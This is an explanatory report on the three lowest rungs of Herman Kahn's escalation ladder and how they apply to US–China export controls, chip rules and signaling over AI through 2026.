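# The lowest rungs of Herman Kahn's escalation ladder and US–China signaling over AI

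## What did Kahn put on the three lowest rungs of his escalation ladder?

Herman Kahn (1922–1983) was an American physicist who became a nuclear strategist. He worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US military, and later founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank near New York. His 1965 book *On Escalation: Metaphors and Scenarios* describes how a quarrel between two nuclear powers might grow into a war. Its escalation ladder lists 44 steps of rising conflict, from a half-pretended crisis to uncontrolled nuclear war. Writers on US–China competition over artificial intelligence have adopted the phrase "escalation ladder", often without Kahn's steps. The moves they discuss, such as export controls, official statements and threats, belong near the bottom of his ladder, if they belong there at all.

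### Why Kahn built a ladder

Kahn (1963) complained that strategists had paid too little attention to crises. In *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate*, a report for the Pentagon, he recalled "more or less formal polls" that he and others had run during his RAND years on how a thermonuclear war was most likely to start. Most analysts ranked war by inadvertence during a very tense crisis first and a deliberate strike during such a crisis second. Yet Kahn estimated that about 90 percent of professional attention in the 1950s had gone to a calculated Soviet attack out of a normal situation, and about 10 percent to an accident out of a normal situation. If war was most likely to start in a crisis, strategists needed a way to study how crises grow.

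According to an article in Prospect, Kahn wrote about escalation in 1960 as though nobody could control it, but by 1965 the peaceful end of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis had suggested that governments might manage a nuclear confrontation one step at a time, at least early on. For *On Escalation*, Kahn drew on briefings he had given to military and civilian experts and revised after a trip to Vietnam.

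Kahn called the ladder a "scenario generator". The user starts from some disagreement, picks a series of steps, and sees what kind of aftermath they lead to. The stage before rung 1 is named "Disagreement—Cold War", in which the rivals are at odds but have not begun to escalate, and the "Aftermaths" come after rung 44. Six thresholds divide the rungs into seven groups. These thresholds are widely recognized boundaries at which the character of the conflict changes sharply.

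| Rungs | Group | Threshold at its upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis maneuvering | Don't rock the boat |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | No nuclear use |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Central sanctuary |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Central war |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | City targeting |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | none |

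The ladder was not a forecast. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of extracts, quotes Kahn on the many paths from a low-level crisis to all-out war, "none of which are necessarily or inexorably to be followed." States can skip rungs or come back down. Kahn also offered a second image, a department store with seven floors and a choice of goods on each. It may suit the lowest group of rungs better, since a government can issue a formal declaration without first recalling an ambassador. He had the United States and the Soviet Union in mind throughout, and granted that the result was "in some senses an American rather than a Soviet ladder."

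### What counts as subcrisis maneuvering

Kahn left most friction between rivals off his ladder. He covered the lowest rungs in a chapter called "Disagreements and Subcrisis Maneuvering". Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces a passage in which he excludes day-to-day maneuvers that do not raise the possibility of escalation and includes only those that manipulate the fear of escalation or of "eruption", a sudden jump to large-scale war.

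If Soviet officials hold up an American trade delegation for a day because a form is missing, that is ordinary friction. If Moscow orders the same delay during a quarrel over Berlin, and Washington starts to wonder what will come next, the delay may pass the test. Neither the type of act nor the damage it does decides whether it passes. Intention does not entirely decide it either, because Kahn wrote that states may manipulate the fear "either deliberately or otherwise", so an act can pass even if the government behind it did not intend to send a message.

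Delaying a delegation or recalling an ambassador hurts hardly anyone. Kahn held that such acts have force because the middle and upper rungs "cast a long shadow before them". The possibility of nuclear war influences what states do even when they are far from violence and no one has openly threatened it. In a passage that Wohlstetter reproduces from the opening pages of the book, Kahn argued that what usually deters a state from escalating is fear that the other side will react, or overreact, more than the drawbacks of the step itself. It follows that a small act, such as a trade measure, lacks this added force when neither side can picture it leading to anything worse.

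### The three rungs

On **rung 1, the ostensible crisis**, one or both sides use the language of crisis, but with some pretense. They assert, more or less openly and "not quite believably", that they will climb the ladder unless the dispute ends quickly. Early readers interpreted this differently. Rosenblatt, in the *Harvard Crimson* review *On War and Violence, Real and Abstract*, described a crisis in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously. The political scientist R. J. Rummel, in *Comparative Dynamics Of International Conflict* (1979), described an actual exchange of warnings and threats that both sides try to make credible. Kahn's own wording falls between these readings, because the threat is explicit but not fully believed, and one side can make it alone.

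The Berlin note of November 1958 is a fair example, though this report classifies it by applying Kahn's definition. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposed to turn West Berlin into a "free city", and said that if there was no adequate agreement within six months, the Soviet Union would give East Germany control of access to the city. George and Smoke (1974) found in the note all the elements of a classical ultimatum: a demand, a time limit and a threatened sanction. But another passage seemed to imply that the deadline might apply only to the start of negotiations, and two days later Khrushchev said as much in private. The deadline was therefore less firm than it first appeared. The fit is not perfect, because Kahn also listed diplomatic notes under rung 3.

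**Rung 2** consists of political, economic and diplomatic gestures. A gesture is a lawful act that is unfriendly, unfair, discourteous or threatening, and that a state uses to punish its opponent, apply pressure or convey a message. Rummel's examples are the recall of an ambassador, the denunciation of a treaty and a vigorous propaganda campaign. President Carter's response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, in January 1980, came too late for the book but closely matches its wording, since every measure was legal under American law and meant to be noticed. Carter recalled the US ambassador from Moscow, held back 17 million tons of grain that the Soviet Union had ordered, stopped licensing high-technology exports to it, and asked the Senate to delay a vote on an arms treaty.

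The entry test covers acts that unintentionally play on the fear of escalation, but Kahn defines a gesture as an act done *to* punish, pressure or tell the other side something. If a government adopts a measure for some other reason and it frightens the rival anyway, the measure passes the test for the whole group but does not quite meet the definition of rung 2, so it has no obvious place in Kahn's text.

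**Rung 3 consists of solemn and formal declarations**, which are purely verbal acts meant to show resolve and commitment. Kahn named legislative resolutions, formal executive announcements and diplomatic notes. A declaration may address a particular dispute or tell other nations what a state's policy is in some part of the world. Kahn may have ranked these declarations above economic penalties partly because of how he measured escalation. Arms Control Wonk (2009) lists the factors he thought determined its degree, including closeness to all-out war, provocation, the breaking of precedents, and the resolve or recklessness a state has demonstrated. A formal pledge shows resolve even though it harms nobody. Rummel called rung 3 a watershed because the declaring state has made clear that it is willing to go further.

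Kahn added that one can often think of a declaration as a "pre-emptive or preventive escalation". The state goes up a step now so that its opponent will not take the next one. The Formosa Resolution of 1955 is an example, although this is again the report's own classification. U.S. Congress' *Joint Resolution* cited Chinese Communist threats against Formosa, now usually called Taiwan, and authorized President Eisenhower to use the armed forces to protect it. It gave advance notice of a response to an attack that had not happened. Waxman (2019), in *Remembering Eisenhower’s Formosa AUMF*, notes that the authorization was open-ended, that it contemplated the possible use of nuclear weapons, and that no president ever invoked it. One would expect it to go uninvoked if the declaration had deterred China, but also if China had never planned to invade. The resolution took the form of a rung 3 act,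 but the conflict around it was higher on the ladder because there was fighting over nearby islands at the time.

Three years later, in a second crisis over the strait, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles issued a statement at Newport, Rhode Island, restating the American interest in Taiwan. According to Defense One (2025), some critics thought that conciliatory phrases such as "earnestly hope" weakened it. Even a solemn declaration may therefore fail to convince an opponent of a state's resolve.

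### Signals and denial

Kahn's purposes for these rungs were to show resolve and convey messages, which later writers call signaling. A signal is an act or statement meant to change what a rival believes about one's intentions or resolve. A costly signal is one that a bluffing state would find harder to send than a sincere one. The difference matters because, as the economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, some threats are persuasive by themselves, some need work, and "some are bound to look like bluffs". Denial means keeping a capability out of a rival's hands, whatever message the act sends, and Kahn did not include it among the purposes he gave for a gesture. Carter's halt to high-technology licenses could serve as both a signal of anger and denial, and the act alone does not show which purpose mattered more.

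### What changes at rung 4

The first threshold, "Don't rock the boat", is above the declarations. Two nuclear powers hesitate to let even a small crisis start because they know it could get out of hand, perhaps by accident. Subcrisis maneuvering exploits that hesitation without crossing the threshold.

Rung 4 is a hardening of positions, a confrontation of wills. Kahn wrote that a dispute reaches this rung as soon as negotiations become much more coercive than "contractual", relying more on threats than on terms both sides might accept. The antagonists now try to make their commitments believable by "bridge-burning". They deliberately raise the stakes or tie several issues together, so that the other side will find it harder to believe that they can be made to back down. Bridge-burning can work as a costly signal because a state suffers the added losses only if it retreats, and a bluffing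 state expects to retreat. On rung 5, the show of force, a government hints through its actions that violence is thinkable, and on rung 6 it begins to mobilize.

The line between rungs 3 and 4 is less clear than the threshold suggests. Rummel pointed out that threats, and worry about their credibility, already appear at rung 1, so coercion cannot be what makes rung 4 new. Rummel thought the remark about coercive negotiation was inconsistent with Kahn's account of the lower rungs and gave it little weight. Some of the distinction remains if we compare how hard it is to back down. A government can usually drop the matter after a gesture or a declaration and bear the consequences, but by rung 4 it has deliberately made those consequences severe. This reading goes a little beyond Kahn's text, but it gives an observer something to check.

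### Economic and legal pressure higher up

Lawful, nonviolent pressure appears twice more, much higher on the ladder. At rung 7, "legal" harassment, a state targets its opponent's prestige, property or people in a very hostile and provocative way, but within international law. Kahn's heading for this rung includes "retortions", a term for lawful retaliation, and he ‌also uses that term for rung 2 gestures once they become very hostile. The two rungs therefore differ in hostility, not in legality, and Kahn gave no way to measure hostility. Rummel puts embargoes and boycotts at rung 7, so an analyst who places a trade ban at rung 2 should explain why it is not hostile enough for rung 7.

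Rung 20, the "peaceful" worldwide embargo or blockade, is the last rung before the threshold of nuclear use. It ranks above nuclear ultimatums (rung 16) and even a limited "justifiable" attack on the opponent's military forces (rung 19). Kahn called it an extreme measure of nonviolent coercion. He thought it more escalatory than the steps below it because a blockade keeps up the pressure every day until one side gives way, whereas a limited attack ends. An economic measure can thus rank high on the ladder because of its scope and duration, even if no shots are fired.

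### An analyst's use of the low rungs: Russia and Ukraine

*Managing Crises in the Information Age* (Georgetown Security Studies Review, 2022) assigns recent events to Kahn's numbered rungs, which analysts rarely do. In its account, Vladimir Putin's subcrisis maneuvering lasted for years. He first established a crisis as grounds for conflict (rung 1), then used political, economic and diplomatic actions to suggest that it endangered vital Russian interests (rung 2), and reinforced that message by repeating it (rung 3). Russian threats became more pointed and more frequent in January and February 2022 (rung 4), and troops massed on Ukraine's borders (rungs 5 and 6). The article concludes that the ladder fits the events well, although a few rungs were skipped or came late.

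The upper part of this is easier to accept than the lower. Massed troops are plainly a show of force, but the article names no act for rung 2, and repeated rhetoric is not what Kahn meant by a solemn and formal declaration, which is rung 3. The draft treaties that Russia published in December 2021, which demanded that NATO stop expanding, would fit his definition of rung 3 better. The larger difficulty is that the article treats the fighting in eastern Ukraine, which had gone on since 2014, as context, whereas Kahn put violence through unattributed or paramilitary channels at rung 8. The years before 2022 can count as subcrisis maneuvering only if the dispute on the ladder is the one between Russia and the West, and the article doesn't specify which dispute it means.

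## Are AI export controls signals, or attempts to hold a rival back?

Gestures on Kahn's rung 2 are meant to punish, pressure or send a message. An export control looks like one of these, but the US controls that opened the contest over AI chips had another official purpose. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, restricted sales to China of high-performance computing chips and of the equipment for making them. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), quotes the government's explanation that China used such items to produce advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. These are reasons to deny China the technology, and they would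 apply even if Chinese leaders read no message into the rules.

The US may have had reasons for the controls beyond the official ones. CSIS writes that the Biden administration saw export controls as an underused tool for slowing China's development of advanced AI. This aim is wider than keeping chips out of weapons, but it is still denial. Between 2014 and 2018, the US added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to its Entity List, a register of foreign firms subject to special export restrictions. In 2024 it added 264, many of which had helped Russia get around export controls. Even so, CSIS thinks the number of additions began to signal that Washington distrusted large parts of Chinese industry. Beijing took the 2022 rules as coercion meant to hobble its technological rise. If the rules also made Beijing fear escalation without being intended to, they have no obvious place in Kahn's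 text.

### One control, four possible places

CSIS does not use Kahn's rungs. The table applies his definitions to a hypothetical US license requirement for AI chips, and the requirement's rung changes a lot depending on its purpose and breadth.

| Form of the control | Place on the ladder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officials add a faster chip to an existing list, and neither side expects anything to follow | Before rung 1 | Ordinary friction, with no fear of escalation |
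| Officials add the same chip in answer to a Chinese act, and offer to remove it if Beijing reverses course | Rung 2 | A lawful act meant to punish and press |
| Officials also cancel licenses already granted and blacklist hundreds of firms at once | Rung 7 | Lawful, but very hostile and provocative |
| The US and its allies stop nearly all trade with China, and keep this up until Beijing gives way | Near rung 20 | Worldwide scope and continuous pressure |

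The actual chip rules resemble the last row in their reach. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, a good made abroad falls under US law if certain American technology was used to make it. Washington used this rule to claim authority over chipmaking machines from the Dutch firm ASML until the Netherlands adopted comparable controls. But the chip rules cover a small class of goods and most US–China trade continues, so rung 20 is a poor fit.

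### The exchange of 2025

China had built its own system by then. It adopted an export control law in 2020, modeled heavily on the American one, and from 2023 it required licenses for gallium, germanium, graphite and other materials. CSIS gives the order of events that followed:

- **April:** President Trump announced very high tariffs. China answered by adding several rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons, to its control list. Shipments slowed at once.
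- **May:** The Commerce Department clarified its rules on Ascend, the AI chip made by the Chinese company Huawei. China then stopped exporting rare earths entirely, to every country. The US restricted sales of chip-design software and of ethane, a raw material for plastics, and suspended licenses it had already granted for machine tools and aviation equipment.
- **June:** China agreed to license rare earth exports. The US agreed to lift its new controls and to allow licensed sales of the H20, an Nvidia AI chip. It also committed itself, at least implicitly, to issue no new export controls on China.
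- **Late September:** The US issued its "affiliates" rule, which extended existing controls to the subsidiaries of Chinese companies already on its lists.
- **October:** Two weeks later China announced a comprehensive control system for rare earths, with authority over goods made in other countries that contained Chinese material. After talks in Busan at the end of the month, the US suspended the affiliates rule and China suspended the most far-reaching parts of its system, for one year.

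CSIS criticized that spring's measures as "merely bargaining chips intended to impose costs and gain leverage", because it believes export controls exist to protect national security. But its description fits Kahn's definition of a gesture almost exactly, since imposing costs is a way to punish a rival and gaining leverage is a way to press it. The ethane curb is the clearest example because ethane has no clear bearing on national security, so there was hardly any security advantage to deny. China's complete halt to rare earth exports fits rung 7 better, given that it also hurt countries outside the dispute.

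The affiliates rule is harder to classify. It closed a loophole that let listed companies buy through subsidiaries, so it can be read as maintaining a policy of denial. But it came three months after the June bargain, and Beijing treated it as a hostile act and responded in kind.

Which side could better withstand another round is disputed. Rare earth controls hurt quickly. When China imposed targeted controls on Japan in January 2026, its rare earth shipments there fell 78 percent in two months, according to CSIS. Chip controls work more slowly, since China keeps the chips it already has, but they deny it chips better than any it can yet make. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis from a New York research firm, describes two American camps. Hawks want the US to use its lead in compute while it lasts. Others, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue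 that China's dependence on American chips gives the US leverage, which tighter controls would throw away. Both governments settled quickly in June and again in October, which suggests that neither was confident of winning a longer contest, although each may simply have got what it wanted.

### China's draft list of October 2026

Some Chinese controls in 2026 were open retaliation and clearly belong on rung 2. In June, after the Pentagon expanded its list of "Chinese military companies", Beijing barred exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) to ten American firms. A commerce ministry spokesperson called this a direct response. China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026) calls the ban largely symbolic and cites the analyst Hu Xinyue, who thought Beijing had chosen targets that would cause some damage without upsetting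 the wider relationship. In August, China tightened controls on drones and their key components as part of a package that China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) presented as an answer to US restrictions.

In the draft of October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalog of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require licenses for 26. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents built for settings such as national defense. Restrictions could apply to models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training)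 or with certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size.

The exemptions are wide. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua, adds that open-source exports would get automatic licenses.

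The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Its examples included technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. It called the revision routine and said it targeted no particular country. Other Chinese accounts were less neutral. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, complaining that "certain countries" restricted China's research while forcing it to transfer technology. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) cites officials and experts who saw the draft as "a clear signal of the country's resolve" to safeguard national security and protect core technologies.

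The timing supports either reading. The draft appeared weeks after the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, and close to when the one-year suspensions from 2025 were originally due to end. Yet Reuters had reported in July that officials were talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and others about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, so the idea predated the autumn's diplomacy. Beijing also left itself room to retreat, because the ministries took comments until November 15 and could still drop items. They have removed technologies from the catalog in earlier revisions. But a requirement that exporters register certain transfers in advance took effect immediately.

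Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, saw China's draft export controls as proof that the trade truce was fragile and warned that Washington might soon retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Her reading is informed, but it is not the US government's. By Kahn's definitions, the draft falls mostly below the ladder's first rung, though the way state media presented it has a trace of rung 2. The exemptions are the strongest evidence for this, because a government that wanted to punish American users would be unlikely to let them keep using its best models online.

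### The US rule on remote access

A month later the US closed a gap in its controls. Chinese companies could not freely import the best Nvidia chips, but they could legally rent time on them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to any overseas data center that supplies significant compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Because the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, it also requires licenses for shipments to those countries, with an exception for American companies.

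Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, puts "significant" at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. That equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than it takes to train a leading model. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

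The control's stated aim is denial. The bureau says it will undermine the ability of companies in countries of concern to train advanced models, and calls it a "logical extension" of controls already in force. The plainest threats in the document are for third countries, whose governments may face import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system if they tolerate evasion.

The rule's timing looked like a signal. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security filed the rule on November 16 and that Beijing criticized it the next day, hours before President Trump was due in Shenzhen, where he expected to meet President Xi. In a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written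 the rule, which is unusual for an export control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led the 2025 trade talks with China.

But the rule also has good explanations unrelated to the summit. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US officials were already mapping how Chinese firms rented chips abroad, after the release of Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. In early November, leaks exposed the suspected diversion of chips through a Singapore firm, and lawyers expected Congress to question the administration closely. The summit therefore probably had little influence on the rule's content. Officials may still have chosen the date with the summit in mind, but the public record doesn't show whether they did.

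Washington can loosen the rule without repealing it, because the bureau decides license applications case by case. The rule took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, and the bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a license. Some effects will be slower to undo. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an industry analysis, cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries and that banks have put related loans on hold.

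Beijing read the rule as pressure. A foreign ministry spokesperson called it "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). With the second phrase, the spokesperson disputed the rule's legality, and therefore its place on rung 2. But China claimed the same kind of reach in its own rare earth system of October 2025, which weakens the objection. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and promised countermeasures if the US persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. Neither ministry named a countermeasure, whereas a year earlier China had answered the affiliates rule with a new control system.

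### How much can controls deny?

If the controls are denial, they should leave China with less compute than it would otherwise have. Rhodium Group estimates the effect by comparing the compute installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese firms under two policies. In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large US cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access, stop chip smuggling and withdraw the licenses that let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip. Rhodium estimates that in 2027 the US would have 6 times as much compute as Chinese firms in the transactional scenario and 12 times as much in the strict one. The result for 2030 depends on how fast China expands its own chip production.

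| US compute as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional scenario | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict scenario | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The strict figures assume tighter enforcement than the US has ever achieved. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They base this partly on trade records, in which China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. Much of that gap arises because China records where a good was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped, and some of the servers contain no AI chips. But servers routed through Malaysia and Indonesia are so expensive that many of them probably do contain AI chips. Chinese companies may also still build data centers in the United States and use them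 from abroad. Rhodium thinks a muddled path between its two scenarios is more likely than either, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

The case for strict controls depends on timing. Supporters, who according to Rhodium include the AI company Anthropic, expect AI systems to begin building their own successors within months, and think this could give the leader a decisive advantage. If they are right, the gap between the US and China in 2027 matters far more than the gap in 2030. They add that the US can risk slowing its own development for safety's sake only if controls slow China too. The claim that controls hold China back has support even in Chinese state media. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang concedes that the performance gap between the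 best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time".

The opposing camp holds that controls provoke China into replacing what it can no longer buy. The same article also offers some support for this view, since another analyst, Ma Jihua, expects a long halt in H200 sales to speed the move to domestic chips. CSIS agrees that US restrictions made Chinese firms and research organizations invest in substitutes at an unprecedented pace, including some that had been less committed to doing so. It also notes that China had long wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology, so the controls can explain only part of the effort.

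Rhodium's figures show how much depends on the size of that part. If Chinese chip production kept growing slowly under strict controls, the gap in 2030 would be 17 times instead of 5. If the controls turned slow growth into fast growth, the gap would be 5 times under either policy, and the entire gain by 2030 would disappear, though the advantage in 2027 would remain. Someone who expects AI to advance gradually therefore has much less reason to accept the drawbacks of strict controls than someone who expects a sudden jump. The estimates concern only denial, and a control that failed to reduce China's compute could still convince Beijing that Washington was hostile.

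### What a government loses by trading a control away

According to CSIS, the US used to change its export controls only when an adversary's behavior, the technology or the threat changed. In June 2025 it relaxed them in return for rare earths. Suppose a government says a chip must not reach its rival because it would help build weapons, then allows the sale in exchange for minerals. The chip can still do the same things, so either the danger was smaller than the government had claimed or it wanted the minerals even more, and outsiders can't easily tell which. CSIS reports that allies now worry about being left exposed if they join an American control and Washington then reverses it.

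American weapons makers need rare earths, so the US government could reasonably trade away an export control to get them, giving up one security interest to protect another. Such a trade weakens the claim that security required the control, but does not refute it.

A deeper conflict between the two purposes is that a signal can press a rival into concessions only if the rival believes the sender will withdraw the control afterwards, while denial works only if the control stays. The 2025 curb on chip-design software served neither purpose for long. Washington lifted it within weeks, so it denied China very little, but Beijing had already moved money to local software companies and felt no less urgency after the American programs returned.

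Keeping a control in place can itself be a costly signal. In a CSIS survey from March 2026, 54 percent of semiconductor and information technology companies said they had lost business because of licensing delays. Only a government that sincerely fears Chinese military AI gets something in return for such losses, so years of enforcement are some evidence of sincerity. A control that lasts a few weeks is almost no evidence. The remote-access rule will soon provide a test, since its 90-day deadline for existing data centers falls on February 17, 2027. If the bureau bases its licensing decisions on the risk that Chinese developers will train advanced models, that will support the claim that the controls are meant to hold China back. If it relaxes the rule in return for soybeans or rare earths, Beijing will have reason to treat the next control as the start of a negotiation.

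## When do declarations and talk of crisis over AI carry weight?

A government gives up almost nothing by issuing a statement, whereas an export control costs American companies sales for as long as it stays in force. Two of Kahn's three lowest rungs consist of statements: the half-believed language of crisis on rung 1 and the solemn declaration on rung 3. Rivals have good reason to discount both, because a government that is bluffing will announce its resolve just as a sincere one will. Making the gesture more dramatic does not solve this problem. In a passage that Baloogan Campaign Wiki reproduces, Kahn wrote that a complete diplomatic break with Moscow, which some right-wing Americans wanted at the time, might in some circumstances look like "a foolish or frivolous gesture".

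### What a warning adds

A warning that is easy to issue gives a rival little information, because bluffers issue it almost as often as resolved states do. Suppose a rival thinks a state is equally likely to be resolved or bluffing, and that resolved states issue a certain warning 90 percent of the time and bluffers 80 percent of the time. Out of 100 states, half of each kind, 45 resolved states and 40 bluffers would give the warning. A rival that hears it should raise its estimate of the chance that the state is resolved only from 50 percent to 53 percent (45 in 85).

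Now suppose the warning is risky for a state that does not mean it, so only 30 percent of bluffers issue one. The warning then comes from 45 resolved states and 15 bluffers, and the rival's belief that the warning state is resolved rises to 75 percent. Silence also becomes more informative. The chance that a silent state is resolved is one in eight, compared with one in three when bluffing carries little risk.

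A cost makes a warning more convincing only if it deters bluffers more than sincere states. If it halved the rates at which sincere states and bluffers issue the warning, to 45 and 40 percent, the warning would again raise the rival's belief that the state is sincere to only 53 percent.

### Four ways to make a statement costly

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) described two ways leaders can make threats and commitments credible. They can tie their hands by creating "audience costs", such as the anger of voters at home, which they suffer only if they fail to follow through. Or they can sink costs by paying up front for an action such as mobilizing troops. In his model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war.

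Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the sender's later conduct changes it. These two differences allow four combinations, and Quek called the two that Fearon had left out "installment costs" and "reducible costs." Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

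| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Examples in AI, from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only after breaking its word | Public commitments to test AI models, votes in multilateral bodies |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever happens next | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens next | Sustained verification of AI systems, tools that account for the chips in data centers |
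| Reducible costs | At once, but following through recovers some of the cost | Investments in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

Reducible costs are the least familiar of these. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters during a dispute. It pays for them immediately, but the shelters offset some of that cost if it carries out its threat and goes to war, because fewer of its civilians die.

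In Quek's controlled experiments, three of the mechanisms made a message more credible only if the cost was high. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. These experiments differ greatly from a decision in Beijing, but they suggest that a government gains little by attaching a token cost to its words.

Real signals also mix sunk costs with tied hands. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) showed that mobilizing troops sinks costs and also ties hands by raising the chance of winning a war, and that bluffing then becomes possible again. Fearon was puzzled that the logic ruling out bluffing in his model doesn't operate in every historical case.

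By these definitions, the sales that American chip companies lose under export controls are mostly installment costs. Quek noted that a promise of future installments may itself need backing if the sender can stop paying them. In June 2025, Washington traded controls away, which showed that it could stop.

AI also complicates signaling because private companies lead its development and may see a signal's costs differently from governments. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* argues that messages can be powerful when governments and companies send them together. This implies that a government's pledge carries less weight when the companies building the systems say something different.

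### Is the "AI race" an ostensible crisis?

Talk of an AI race or an AI war sounds like rung 1 of Kahn's ladder, which involves half-pretended threats to escalate if a dispute drags on. Researchers who study this rhetoric do not use Kahn's rungs. Whether it belongs on rung 1 depends on who is talking, to whom, and what they threaten.

Much of the talk of crisis over AI comes from companies that want something from the US government. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes a full-page newspaper advertisement by Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In the ad, which appeared the day after the 2025 inauguration, Wang told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action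 Plan, and cited competition with China as a reason to build data centers faster and loosen copyright rules.

Companies have used the same argument against regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill that would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." A political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it said would help China gain superiority.

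The best evidence of pretense is a warning that Sam Altman of OpenAI gave American intelligence officials in 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. He told them that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as people can.

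This is one official's judgment of one company. A commercial motive does not show that a speaker is insincere, and Transformer grants that some advocates are true believers. The Biden administration's senior officials seem to have been, since they built the 2022 chip controls partly around the fear that China would reach AGI first. (Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for research at CSET and RAND, which helped to shape that policy.)

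The call to race for AGI with the most official standing came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In 2024 it recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The comparison to the project that built the atomic bomb is alarming, but the commission cannot commit the United States to anything, and its recommendation was not a declaration of policy.

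Most of this rhetoric contains no demand. In his Berlin note, Khrushchev told the Western powers what they had to agree to and by when. Talk of an AI race includes no request that Beijing could grant, and no threat of a further step if Beijing refuses. It also doesn't show what Washington will do, because people who want opposite policies use the same words. Anthropic and Nvidia, for example, both appeal to the contest with China but take opposite sides on chip controls. By Kahn's definition, then, most of the rhetoric falls short of rung 1, even where it involves some pretense.

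### Does it matter that the audience is American?

Talk of an AI race is largely intended for presidents, legislators and voters at home, which is an objection to treating it as a signal at all. An advertisement for a Pentagon budget, for example, is not meant to change minds in Beijing.

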